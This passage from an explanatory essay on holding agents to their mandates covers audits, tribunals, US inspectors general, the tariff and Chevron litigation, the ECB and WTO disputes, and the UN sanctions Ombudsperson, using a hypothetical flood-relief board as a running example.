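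Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could not anticipate the lottery. A mayor who knows the audit schedule knows when it is safe to steal, so random timing may be one reason the effect lasted longer in Brazil. This explanation is a guess, because the countries also differ in their courts, their politics and the size of their municipalities. Whatever the reason, auditing the flood-relief board only in its first year would give weak protection by the fourth year.

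### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

An auditor is also an agent, who may be lazy, biased or corrupt. Olken's trial was needed because more audits might only lead corrupt auditors to share the money with corrupt officials. In Java, the auditors' scores for record-keeping did at least correlate with the amount of missing money that the independent engineers found.

In Gujarat the auditors were much less reliable. State rules required heavily polluting factories to have a private firm audit them each year and to submit the report to the pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer to a competitor willing to report lower ones.

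Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories into two groups at random. One group kept the existing system for two years. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
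- They sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors changed them only enough for the factories to pass.

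Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. They presumably did so because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings and act on the worst.

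The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Payment from a central fund would probably achieve little if the factory could still choose the auditor, and random assignment would not stop a lazy auditor from inventing a number instead of measuring. Repeat measurements address this by applying the deterrence condition to the auditor.

A similar problem arises when a company hires its own accountants or an AI developer picks and pays its external auditors. In Eastmere, the assembly could draw the auditor's name from a list of qualified firms, pay the fee itself and have a surveyor remeasure a few of the tidemarks.

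### Leaving auctions to avoid the auditor

Honest agents also change their behaviour when they expect an audit, sometimes for the worse. In *Distortion by Audit*, Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz studied how public bodies in Chile buy goods and services. The law encourages these bodies to hold auctions open to competing suppliers and to limit direct purchases from suppliers they pick themselves. But an auction involves many more steps than a direct purchase, and the national comptroller's auditors had a checklist for each step.

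Suppose every step of a purchase carries a 5 per cent chance of an innocent slip that an auditor will report. An official who runs an auction with 20 steps has a 64 per cent chance of at least one bad finding, compared with 26 per cent for a direct purchase with six steps. A careful official who wants a clean report will therefore avoid auctions, even though direct purchases offer a corrupt official more opportunities.

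Chile's comptroller used a risk score to decide which public bodies to audit, and those just above a cut-off were much more likely to be audited than similar ones just below it. Gerardino and her colleagues compared the two groups and found that audits led bodies to use fewer auctions and more direct purchases. The result strictly applies only to bodies near the cut-offs, but there is no obvious reason why officials at other bodies would respond differently to the same checklist.

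If the flood-relief board's auditor counts every missing signature, the board will soon favour whichever kind of grant needs the fewest signatures. The obvious correction is to judge officials by the share of steps they got wrong, or by how serious the errors were, and to ask why they chose a direct purchase at all.

### Paperwork for auditors

From the 1980s, the British government extended methods designed for company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and much else. Auditors cannot easily tell whether a lecture was good or a patient received the right care. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that auditors therefore tend to examine an organisation's systems for checking itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever records those systems require.

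In his book, subtitled "Rituals of Verification", he argued that this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit reassures the public without improving anything. Or the staff may start to care about what auditors can measure, so that a lecturer, for example, spends the evening documenting a course instead of improving it.

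Power interprets how British institutions changed but does not measure the cost. The Indonesian trial gives his case some support, since many of the auditors' findings concerned ledgers and receipts. It also shows that such findings can be useful. In villages that scored one standard deviation higher on record-keeping, the share of money missing was about 5.5 percentage points lower. Villages that expected an audit also seem to have spent more on materials and labour instead of just tidying their accounts, although Olken's evidence for this is not statistically significant.

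The objection is much stronger for work whose results are hard to observe. A road is easy to check, because someone can dig a hole in it and see how much gravel is there. An auditor can also check most of the flood-relief board's work directly, by visiting a repaired home, measuring the tidemark and testing the wiring. The assembly should therefore spend more of the audit budget on visits than on paperwork, and drop any form that the auditor does not use.

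### Dismissing the inspectors general

An auditor who reports honestly may annoy someone with the power to end the audit. Each US inspector general audits and investigates a federal department from the inside and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Congress created the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The president can dismiss the inspectors general of the main departments, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons specific to the case.

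On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit, reports that they learned of this from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued in February.

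The government argued that the president could remove the inspectors general without meeting any preconditions, according to AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate them. An injunction requires irreparable harm, and she held that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days" did not qualify, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have given Congress 30 days' notice and then lawfully dismissed them.

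Her reasoning follows from the purpose of the notice period, which is to give Congress time to object before it loses an auditor. Congress and the public therefore bore much of the harm, but the plaintiffs were former officials who had lost a month's work. Money can make up for their lost salary, but it can't replace an audit that nobody carried out.

Reyes postponed ruling on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court has since ruled, and *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that lower courts were still working out the consequences for other bodies in November 2026. The inspectors general have continued their case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Reyes told both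 sides in July 2026 to prepare to seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

Congress gave the director of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, firmer protection by requiring a separate advisory board to approve any dismissal. Officials at the parent agency tried to fire the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval, and a court ordered them not to. A federal appeals court upheld that order on 10 November 2026. Judge Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, wrote that requiring the board's approval was consistent with the president's constitutional powers.

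Abramowitz runs a broadcaster, and the constitutional position of inspectors general may be different. But the two statutes also give a court different things to enforce. The first lets the president remove an auditor after waiting a month and giving reasons. Under the second, the board has to agree to the removal, so an injunction can keep the director in post for as long as it refuses.

### What happened to the audits

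Internal audits of the US government continued after the dismissals. In October 2026 the State Department's inspector general reported that the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on employees who had received layoff notices and were on paid leave (Newhouse, 2026, *Cut first, measure later*). Newhouse reported in July that one acting inspector general had called this "the best time" to be doing the job because of the administration's interest in fraud.

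The amount of auditing has fallen, however. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation that studies the civil service, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024, as Newhouse (2026) recounts in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages. The administration also held back funding for the inspectors general's joint council in 2025, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

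Staff numbers have fallen in much of the federal government, so the smaller offices do not by themselves prove an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Events at the Education Department are more troubling. Its inspector general's office reported in June 2026 that layoffs had hindered work Congress required of the department. An acting head of the office appears to have lost the post over that report, according to *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports* (Newhouse, 2026). The report still came out, but the next acting head has an obvious reason to choose a safer subject.

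That kind of caution is hard to measure, because a reader can't see the audits that an office decided not to start. An administration may sincerely want auditors to catch fraud by contractors and benefit claimants, yet discourage them from asking whether it has exceeded its own mandate. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as caught between the executive branch's priorities and the independence that the law gives them.

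The flood-relief board's auditor would be in the same position if the board's chair could dismiss them. The assembly can prevent this by appointing the auditor for a fixed term and allowing early dismissal only by its own vote. It also needs to set the audit budget several years ahead, because otherwise the board could stop the auditor's visits to flooded homes by cutting the funding.

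## Adjudication by an independent tribunal

Suppose an auditor reports that the flood-relief board paid £9,000 to a family in the next valley, and the board replies that its mandate allowed the payment. Neither should decide the dispute, so the assembly sets up a three-member tribunal. The tribunal must decide whether the complainant may bring the case, interpret the mandate, test the payment against it and choose a remedy. The board must then comply with the tribunal's decision.

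### Who may complain

A US federal court would probably dismiss an ordinary taxpayer's challenge at the outset. Plaintiffs must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. Since *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court has generally refused to count a federal taxpayer's tiny share of unlawful spending as such an injury. The rule keeps out people who merely dislike a policy, but it can leave nobody able to challenge an excess of mandate when the harm is small and shared by everyone.

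English courts require only that a challenger have a "sufficient interest" in the case. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged £234 million of British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The group had no money at stake, but the High Court heard the case, partly because nobody else was likely to bring it, and held the aid unlawful. Parliament had granted the power to promote development, and officials had advised that the dam was a bad investment. In Eastmere, the assembly could get much the same benefit by giving standing to the auditor, who already knows about the payment.

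A complainant also has to sue in the right court. Learning Resources and another small business challenged President Trump's emergency tariffs in a federal district court in Washington, while five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the trade court could hear such claims and ordered the dismissal of the district court suit.

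### What the mandate means

A definition can settle the limits of a mandate before anyone sues. Martin (2013), in *Forewarned and Four-Armed*, describes an inquiry into the sexual abuse of children at government hostels in Western Australia. Its powers came from an act on managing the public sector, which defined "public sector" to exclude the police and local councils. The state's solicitor general therefore advised that the inquiry could not examine how police officers and councillors had responded to allegations of abuse. Another inquiry under the same act, into a bushfire near Perth, made recommendations about the police and local government. Martin, then the state's chief justice, thought these were at least arguably outside its powers. But few people would have had a reason to challenge them in court, because recommendations are not binding.

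The tariff case depended on how to read a vaguer law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. The government read those two words, which are separated by 16 others, as a power to tax any product from any country at any rate for any length of time.

Six justices disagreed with the government's reading of the act. The act lists nine things a president may do, and imposing tariffs is not among them. Where Congress has granted power over tariffs, it has done so expressly and usually with limits, such as a 15 per cent ceiling and a 150-day expiry. The sentence that lists the president's powers also covers exports, which the constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

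Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that a court had upheld President Nixon's tariffs in the 1970s under an earlier law with the same wording. He also thought it odd that a president could block every import from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on them. However, a ban raises no revenue, and a legislature has a special reason to keep control of a power that brings the government money without the legislature's vote.

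Three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. The other three relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agent claiming a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation. If the principal's instructions are vague or silent about such a power, the agent lacks it by default. This protects Congress from losing a power by accident, but an agent facing a problem that Congress did not foresee may have to wait for a new law.

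### Testing the act

Tribunals differ in how much of a decision they may reopen. Some review its legality, asking whether the agent was entitled to make it, while others rehear the merits and ask what the decision should have been.

| Complaint against the board | Review of legality | Rehearing of the merits |
|---|---|---|
| It paid a family outside Eastmere | Cancels the grant | Cancels the grant |
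| It paid friendly streets first | Cancels the decision if the complainant proves the purpose | Sets a new order of payment |
| It awarded £7,000 for damage that the household puts at £9,000 | Leaves the award alone unless no reasonable board could have made it | Decides the sum |

Since the 1970s, Australia has had a general federal tribunal that rehears cases on their merits. Judges sat on its early deportation cases, and Martin recalls watching them grapple with how this work differed from the judicial review they were used to. Rehearing corrects more mistakes than judicial review, but it also requires the tribunal to redo the flood-relief board's work, probably with fewer surveyors. It suits cases like the disputed £2,000, in which the tribunal can look at the floor and two builders' quotations, much better than it suits review of the board's general policy.

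An improper purpose is harder to prove than a lack of authority. But in the United States, the *Chenery* rule helps challengers by holding an agency to the reasons it gave when it made its decision.

Even a discretion with no written limits has a purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers near London complained about the prices that a statutory board paid them. The minister could refer such complaints to a committee but refused, arguing that the act left the choice entirely to him. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the act's policy, and that his reasons for refusing did not serve that policy. One of those reasons was the political trouble he would face if the committee agreed with the farmers.

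### The benefit of the doubt

Suppose the mandate covers "homes that took in water" and the board pays for a flooded cellar. The board's surveyors know better than any judge whether a wet cellar makes a house unfit to live in. But the board also benefits from a broad reading, which gives it more homes to help and a stronger case for a larger fund. If a tribunal accepts the board's reading, it gains the surveyors' knowledge but lets the board help set its own limits.

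For 40 years, American courts usually deferred to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had answered the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to questions about the extent of an agency's own powers. Justice Scalia argued for the majority that nobody can separate questions about an agency's jurisdiction from other questions about its statute. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that a court should not defer to an agency before deciding that Congress had given it authority over the matter.

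*Chevron* seems to have helped agencies considerably. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeal courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and about 39 per cent when it decided the question afresh. But judges chose which approach to use, and may have chosen *Chevron* more readily when the agency had a good case.

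The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a rule that made herring boats pay for the government's observers on board. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Where Congress has deliberately given an agency discretion, they check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly.

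Agencies have both won and lost in court since then. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the telecoms regulator's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Another appeals court had upheld similar rules in 2016 and their repeal in 2019, deferring to the regulator both times, so the end of deference at least stopped the law from changing with each administration. In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency over sewage permits but upheld a rule on kits for home-made guns by seven votes to two. In May it told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on how far an environmental review must go, because Congress had left that judgement to the agencies. In July a federal judge in Rhode Island even upheld the herring rule again.

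These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, and even a full count of wins and losses would be hard to interpret, because agencies can respond to stricter courts by writing safer rules. But the cases suggest that courts no longer give agencies the benefit of the doubt about what a statute means, while still giving them much of it on facts and policy. This division makes sense for a principal that wants to keep its agent within its mandate, because the agent's expertise is mostly about facts, and its interest in a wide mandate is strongest when the question is how far its powers extend.

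### Money already collected

A tribunal that finds a breach can cancel the act, forbid its repetition, or order the agent to decide again or to pay. Cancelling an order is easy before anyone has carried it out, but harder afterwards. The US trade court ruled against the emergency tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed, and by February 2026 it had collected them for a year. The two investors in the oil company case were better protected, because the company let them vote until the courts had decided.

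The Supreme Court's majority did not explain how importers should get their money back. Kavanaugh predicted a "mess" and noted that some importers had already passed the cost on to their customers. The Treasury made its first large repayments, nearly $22 billion, in May (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Refunds $22 Billion in Tariffs, Canceling Out Customs Revenue*). By August it had returned more than $115 billion of the $166 billion due (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*). Those still waiting included small businesses that had made errors in their claims and people who had imported goods through another company.

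Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered tariff refunds for every importer, including those who had never sued. ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reports that the government appealed, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits orders benefiting people outside a lawsuit and arguing that the remaining importers are free to sue. Barry Appleton, a law professor, thought the government probably had the better legal argument but objected to the result: "Refunding an unlawful tariff should not be a reward for litigating."

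A class action may solve the problem by making the absent importers parties. The trade court certified one on 8 October 2026, and Rogelberg reports that in November the class's lawyers asked for automatic refunds to more than 330,000 importers. The government had until 9 December to respond.

Hours after losing, the president announced 10 per cent tariffs under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. According to Reason's *Trump keeps coming up with legally dubious tariff justifications* (2026), a critical account, the trade court held these unlawful in May, but they stayed in force during an appeal until they expired after 150 days, on 24 July. He then used Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign practices, to impose tariffs on economies that supply nearly all US imports, saying they had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Small businesses have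 challenged those tariffs too. In early December two companies filed a proposed class action over the expired tariffs, with $31 billion at stake, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*.

Kavanaugh had foreseen this, writing that the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". The ruling achieved more than that phrase suggests, because Section 122 has a ceiling and a time limit, and Section 301 requires an investigation and published findings, which challengers can contest. But Section 301 is also the more durable power, as Wiseman (2026) notes in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. Judges can hold an agent to the conditions of each power it claims, but they take months to do so, and a determined agent can take advantage of the delay.

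### Why governments obey

Courts have no army and little money, so a government that loses a case could ignore the ruling. Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) models why governments often comply. In the model, a legislature passes a law, a court may strike it down, and the legislature then complies with the ruling or evades it. Voters punish evasion only if they notice it and support the court.

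Suppose a government gains 3 from evading a court order but loses 10 if there is a public outcry. It complies if the chance that voters will notice is above 30 per cent. If the court is unpopular and the government would lose only 2 from an outcry, it evades even when voters are certain to notice. Judges who foresee this will be bolder when their orders are simple enough for voters to check. It is much easier to tell whether the flood-relief board has paid a Mill Lane household £9,000 by Friday than whether it has "given proper weight to vulnerable residents".

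In German rulings from the 1980s and 1990s, Vanberg found the constitutional court less willing to strike down laws on complicated subjects, where evasion is hard to see. That fits the model, though judges may also defer on such subjects because they feel less sure of the answer.

A government can get around a court ruling that lacks public support, as Bavaria did. In 1995 the constitutional court held that the state could not require a crucifix in every classroom. Thousands protested the ruling, and within months Bavaria passed a new law that again required crucifixes but let objecting parents ask the school to remove one through a set procedure. Bavaria did this openly, and many of its voters approved.

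If Vanberg is right, a high rate of compliance doesn't prove that a court is powerful, since the court may be avoiding rulings that governments would ignore.

### Two courts and a central bank

In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled on complaints from more than 1,700 people that the European Central Bank (ECB) had exceeded its mandate. The ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, to raise inflation towards the ECB's target. EU treaties give the ECB responsibility for monetary policy and leave general economic policy largely to the member states. The complainants argued that the purchases went beyond monetary policy. They had standing because the German court treats the right to vote as protecting citizens against parliament losing its powers to bodies that voters never authorised.

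The EU's Court of Justice had already upheld the programme in 2018, giving the ECB broad discretion and looking only for manifest errors. The German court, by seven votes to one, called that reasoning incomprehensible. Bond purchases also affect savers, house prices and government borrowing, and the EU court had not made the ECB show that it had weighed those effects against the programme's aim. The German judges concluded that the ECB had exceeded its mandate, and that the EU court had also exceeded its mandate by reviewing the programme so lightly.

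The court could not give orders to the ECB, so it ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB showed that they were proportionate. The ECB may not take instructions from national bodies, so it passed documents to the Bundesbank, which shared them with the German government and parliament. Parliament declared itself satisfied in July, the purchases continued, and in 2021 the court rejected a request to enforce its judgment further.

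The court had asked for something the ECB could easily supply, so compliance was likely and the practical gain was small. The ECB gave a fuller explanation for the same policy, as the SEC had after *Chenery*.

The larger dispute is about who finally decides what a mandate allows. The member states gave the EU limited powers, and the German judges doubted that a court belonging to the EU could be the sole judge of those limits. The EU court had taken a similar position in the *Kadi* judgments, when it refused to give automatic effect to UN sanctions. But if the highest court in each of 27 countries may decide what the ECB can do, the ECB could have 27 different mandates. The German court tried to limit this problem by promising to intervene only when a breach of those limits was manifest and serious, but other courts do not have to show the same restraint. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional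 tribunal, whose independence was itself in dispute, held that parts of the EU's founding treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution.

### What agencies do after losing

A court that reviews only legality usually sends the decision back to the original decision-maker, who may rule against the winner again. After the dairy farmers won in *Padfield*, their complaint went to a committee, which agreed with them, but the minister declined to follow its advice.

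*To the Chevron Station* (1990), by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, traced what happened to US federal agencies' decisions after appeal courts sent them back. The challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of the cases. In Australia, Robin Creyke and John McMillan found that about 60 per cent of people who had won a judicial review eventually got a favourable decision. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies covered different kinds of decision and defined success differently. Both show that reconsideration by the agency often changes the outcome, but that many people who win in court gain only better reasons.

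A ruling can also affect people who never went to court. In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (2010), Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kenia Calvo compared the number of judicial review challenges against English local authorities with the government's scores for the quality of their services. An increase in challenges tended to precede an improvement in an authority's score. This is encouraging, but the challenges weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have caused the improvement. For example, an authority in trouble may attract both lawyers and government inspectors, and the inspectors may be the reason it improved. The scores also measured general performance, so they can't show whether councils kept more closely to their legal powers.

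### Work that judges can see

Review may also change how agents work before anyone sues. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency that can improve a new rule through work that judges can see, such as a detailed record and replies to objections, and work that they can't, such as checking the science carefully. The judges can uphold the rule or strike it down, and must guess its quality from the work they can see.

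An example that meets the model's assumptions shows the effect. Let V and H be the visible and hidden work, in units of ten days. The quality of the rule is 8(√V + √H), and the burden of the work on the agency is (V + H)². The court upholds the rule only if it expects the quality to be at least 17.3.

| | Visible work | Hidden work | Quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 days | 10 days | 16.0 | 12.0 |
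| Review | 18.6 days | 6.4 days | 17.3 | 11.1 |
| The same 25 days, divided equally | 12.5 days | 12.5 days | 17.9 | 11.6 |

Review makes the rule better, because the agency works 25 days instead of 20. But it spends too many of those days on the record and cuts its hidden work by more than a third. The court and the agency would both prefer an equal split between the two, but they can't have it. If the agency knew that 12.5 days on the record were enough, it would do only about nine days of hidden work. The rule's quality would then fall below 17.3, and the court, foreseeing this, would strike the rule down.

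Review can also stop an agency from acting at all. When leaving the old policy in place is worth 11.5 to the agency, it would write the rule if there were no review but abandon it under review, even though both sides would be better off dividing the work equally. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described something similar in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After a series of defeats in court, the US road safety regulator largely gave up writing new standards for cars and turned to recalls, which were easier to defend. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little evidence that such paralysis was widespread.

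Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose more will not help, because an agency that wants its rule upheld is already willing to show its work. Giving the court experts who can understand that work helps more. They also conclude that a sceptical court can make a lazy agency work harder. When the problem is instead that the agency has aims of its own, review does good only by deterring it from acting, and abolishing either the review or the agency's power to act would do at least as well.

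That last result applies to a court that judges a rule's overall quality. Enforcing a mandate can require much less information. A tribunal deciding whether a house is in Eastmere, for example, needs only the address and a map. The model is therefore stronger evidence against letting judges assess how well an agent did an authorised job than against letting them decide whether a job was authorised.

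### An adjudicator accused of excess

A tribunal also has a mandate. The World Trade Organization's seven-member Appellate Body, created in 1995, heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its rulings took effect unless every government, including the winner, agreed to reject them. Under its mandate, it could decide only questions of law, had at most 90 days for each appeal, and could not add to or reduce governments' rights and obligations.

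The United States accused the Appellate Body of breaking all three limits, most fully in a report by the US trade representative in February 2020. The most bitter dispute was over "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign firm is dumping goods, which means selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm sells one machine to America for $10 less than its home price and another for $10 more. On average there is no dumping. If officials count the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, the average margin is $5, and they can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice. The United States replied that no agreement prohibited it, and that the anti-dumping agreement required adjudicators to accept a government's reading whenever the text allowed more than one. It complained that the Appellate Body had in effect nullified this clause, which resembles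 *Chevron*.

The Appellate Body's defenders answer that it had to decide every appeal, however vague the text. The agreement required a "fair comparison" between prices, and ignoring half the evidence hardly seems fair. Governments that disliked a ruling could have adopted a different interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they never did.

The complaint about deadlines is the easiest to verify, since many appeals took longer than 90 days. It is also the least serious, because large cases had become far more complicated. On zeroing, both readings of "fair comparison" seem defensible to an outsider, and governments had written the deference clause for such situations. The United States therefore had a reasonable case that the Appellate Body had gone too far.

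Its remedy was much harder to defend. Appointments needed every government's agreement, which let the United States, which had lost many of these disputes, block them all from 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. A government that lost before a lower panel could then stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body could not hear. The EU, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

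Governments could lawfully correct the Appellate Body by a three-quarters vote, but that threshold was too hard to reach, while a single government could disable the body with a veto. The assembly could make its own tribunal easier to correct and harder to disable. If a simple majority disliked a ruling, it could amend the mandate for future cases, but past rulings would stand. Members whose terms had expired would keep their seats until the assembly chose their successors.

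## How the safeguards depend on one another

A flooded household that is refused a relief grant needs both the flood-relief board's reasons and a tribunal that can overturn the refusal, because either is little use without the other. The UN Security Council had this problem with its list of people linked to al-Qaida. It added safeguards one at a time between 2006 and 2011, partly under pressure from a European court, so we can see what each one achieved before the next was added.

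### Listing without notice or reasons

The Council set up a sanctions committee for the Taliban in 1999 and soon extended its work to al-Qaida. The committee consists of the Council's own 15 members and decides by consensus. When it lists someone, every country must freeze that person's assets and refuse them entry. Under its mandate, it may list only people and organisations associated with the groups the Council has named.

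The list grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001. One government would propose a name, the others had 48 hours to object, and silence counted as consent. The committee did not warn people before listing them or tell them why it had done so. In November 2001 it listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who had worked with a money-transfer network, and Sweden had to freeze their accounts. Listed people could not apply to the committee themselves, so anyone whose own government would not help had no recourse. Two of the three Swedes came off the list in August 2002, after the Swedish government had taken up their case with the United States.

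Many listed people had strong rights on paper, including rights to property and a fair hearing. But UN members have agreed that their duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, and judges hesitated to enforce a right against a Security Council order.

### An office that forwarded letters

In December 2006 the Council created a "focal point", an office in the UN secretariat to which listed people could write directly to ask for removal. This gave them a way to object, but no independent body reviewed their objections. The office forwarded each request to the government that had proposed the name and to the person's countries of citizenship and residence. If no government recommended removal, the request failed. Applicants also had to guess which allegations to answer, because the committee still did not publish its reasons.

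Support from a government was often not enough either. Belgium had proposed listing Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple who ran a charity, and the committee listed them in January 2003. Two years later a Belgian court ordered the government to ask for their removal, and the criminal investigation against them ended without a trial. But only the committee could remove them, and the court had no authority over it. Other committee members disagreed with the removal, so the couple stayed on the list until July 2009.

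### Published reasons

In June 2008 the Council told the committee to publish a short summary of its reasons for each listing and to review every name within two years. Writing the reasons down made somebody look at the old entries. The review covered 488 names and removed 45, including those of some people who had died.

A listed person could now see the main allegations but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who could disprove an allegation still had to send the proof to the governments that had made or accepted it. Pettit's theory requires the body that hears a challenge to be separate from the one that made the decision, and the list had no such body.

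### Kadi's first judgment

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, had been fighting his listing by the Security Council's sanctions committee in the EU's courts since 2001. The EU had frozen his assets by copying the committee's decision into a regulation. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could not review the Security Council's resolution but could review the regulation. Nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him or given him a chance to reply, so the court found that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct its procedure.

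The European Commission obtained the committee's summary of reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November. He had won an explanation, but the freeze stayed in place. The result was similar in *Chenery*, where the managers won a better-reasoned version of the same order.

The judgment mattered more for the list as a whole. If EU courts could annul the sanctions in 27 countries, suspects could keep their money there. Governments that wanted the list to work now had a selfish reason to make it fairer, which is probably why the Council went further the following year.

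### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. According to the UN Security Council (2024), the office took over requests about this list from the focal point that month. The Ombudsperson could question governments, interview the petitioner and report to the committee. For the first time, someone outside the governments compared the allegations with the answers. But the committee still needed consensus to remove a name, so a single member could block a removal regardless of the report.

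The Council changed the default in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it now comes off after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep it or one of them takes the question to the full Council. The committee had followed all the recommendations of the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, by the time she left in 2015.

Kadi applied to the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him. In July 2013, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Kadi on his second listing. It required the EU to have evidence for at least one of the stated reasons. Most of the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU had no evidence for any of them because it had relied on the UN's summary. The court also held that the UN's improved procedure still did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

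### Petitions and results

By March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. These decisions removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

The success rate has fallen, as a comparison with the office's reports for 2018 and 2021 shows.

| Period | Petitions decided | Granted | Share granted |
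|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| August 2018 to December 2021 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The people with the best cases may have applied first, and governments may have listed people more carefully once they knew that someone would check. Either would be a sign of success. But the later Ombudspersons may also have been stricter, and there are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

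The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) describes remaining gaps in the procedure. The committee does not hear people before it lists them. The Ombudsperson considers only whether there is enough information to justify the listing today, so even a successful petitioner gets no ruling on the original decision or the years spent on the list. Yassine Chekkouri waited 14 months from the start of his case to his removal from the list in August 2024.

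The Ombudsperson also has to ask governments for the evidence. In the two cases completed in that six-month period, seven countries did not reply. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported that, in an earlier case, a government said it would stop the Ombudsperson from meeting the petitioner, so they talked by video. The UN's shortage of cash has since delayed an interview. Many listed people also seem not to know that the office exists, which may explain why it receives so few petitions.

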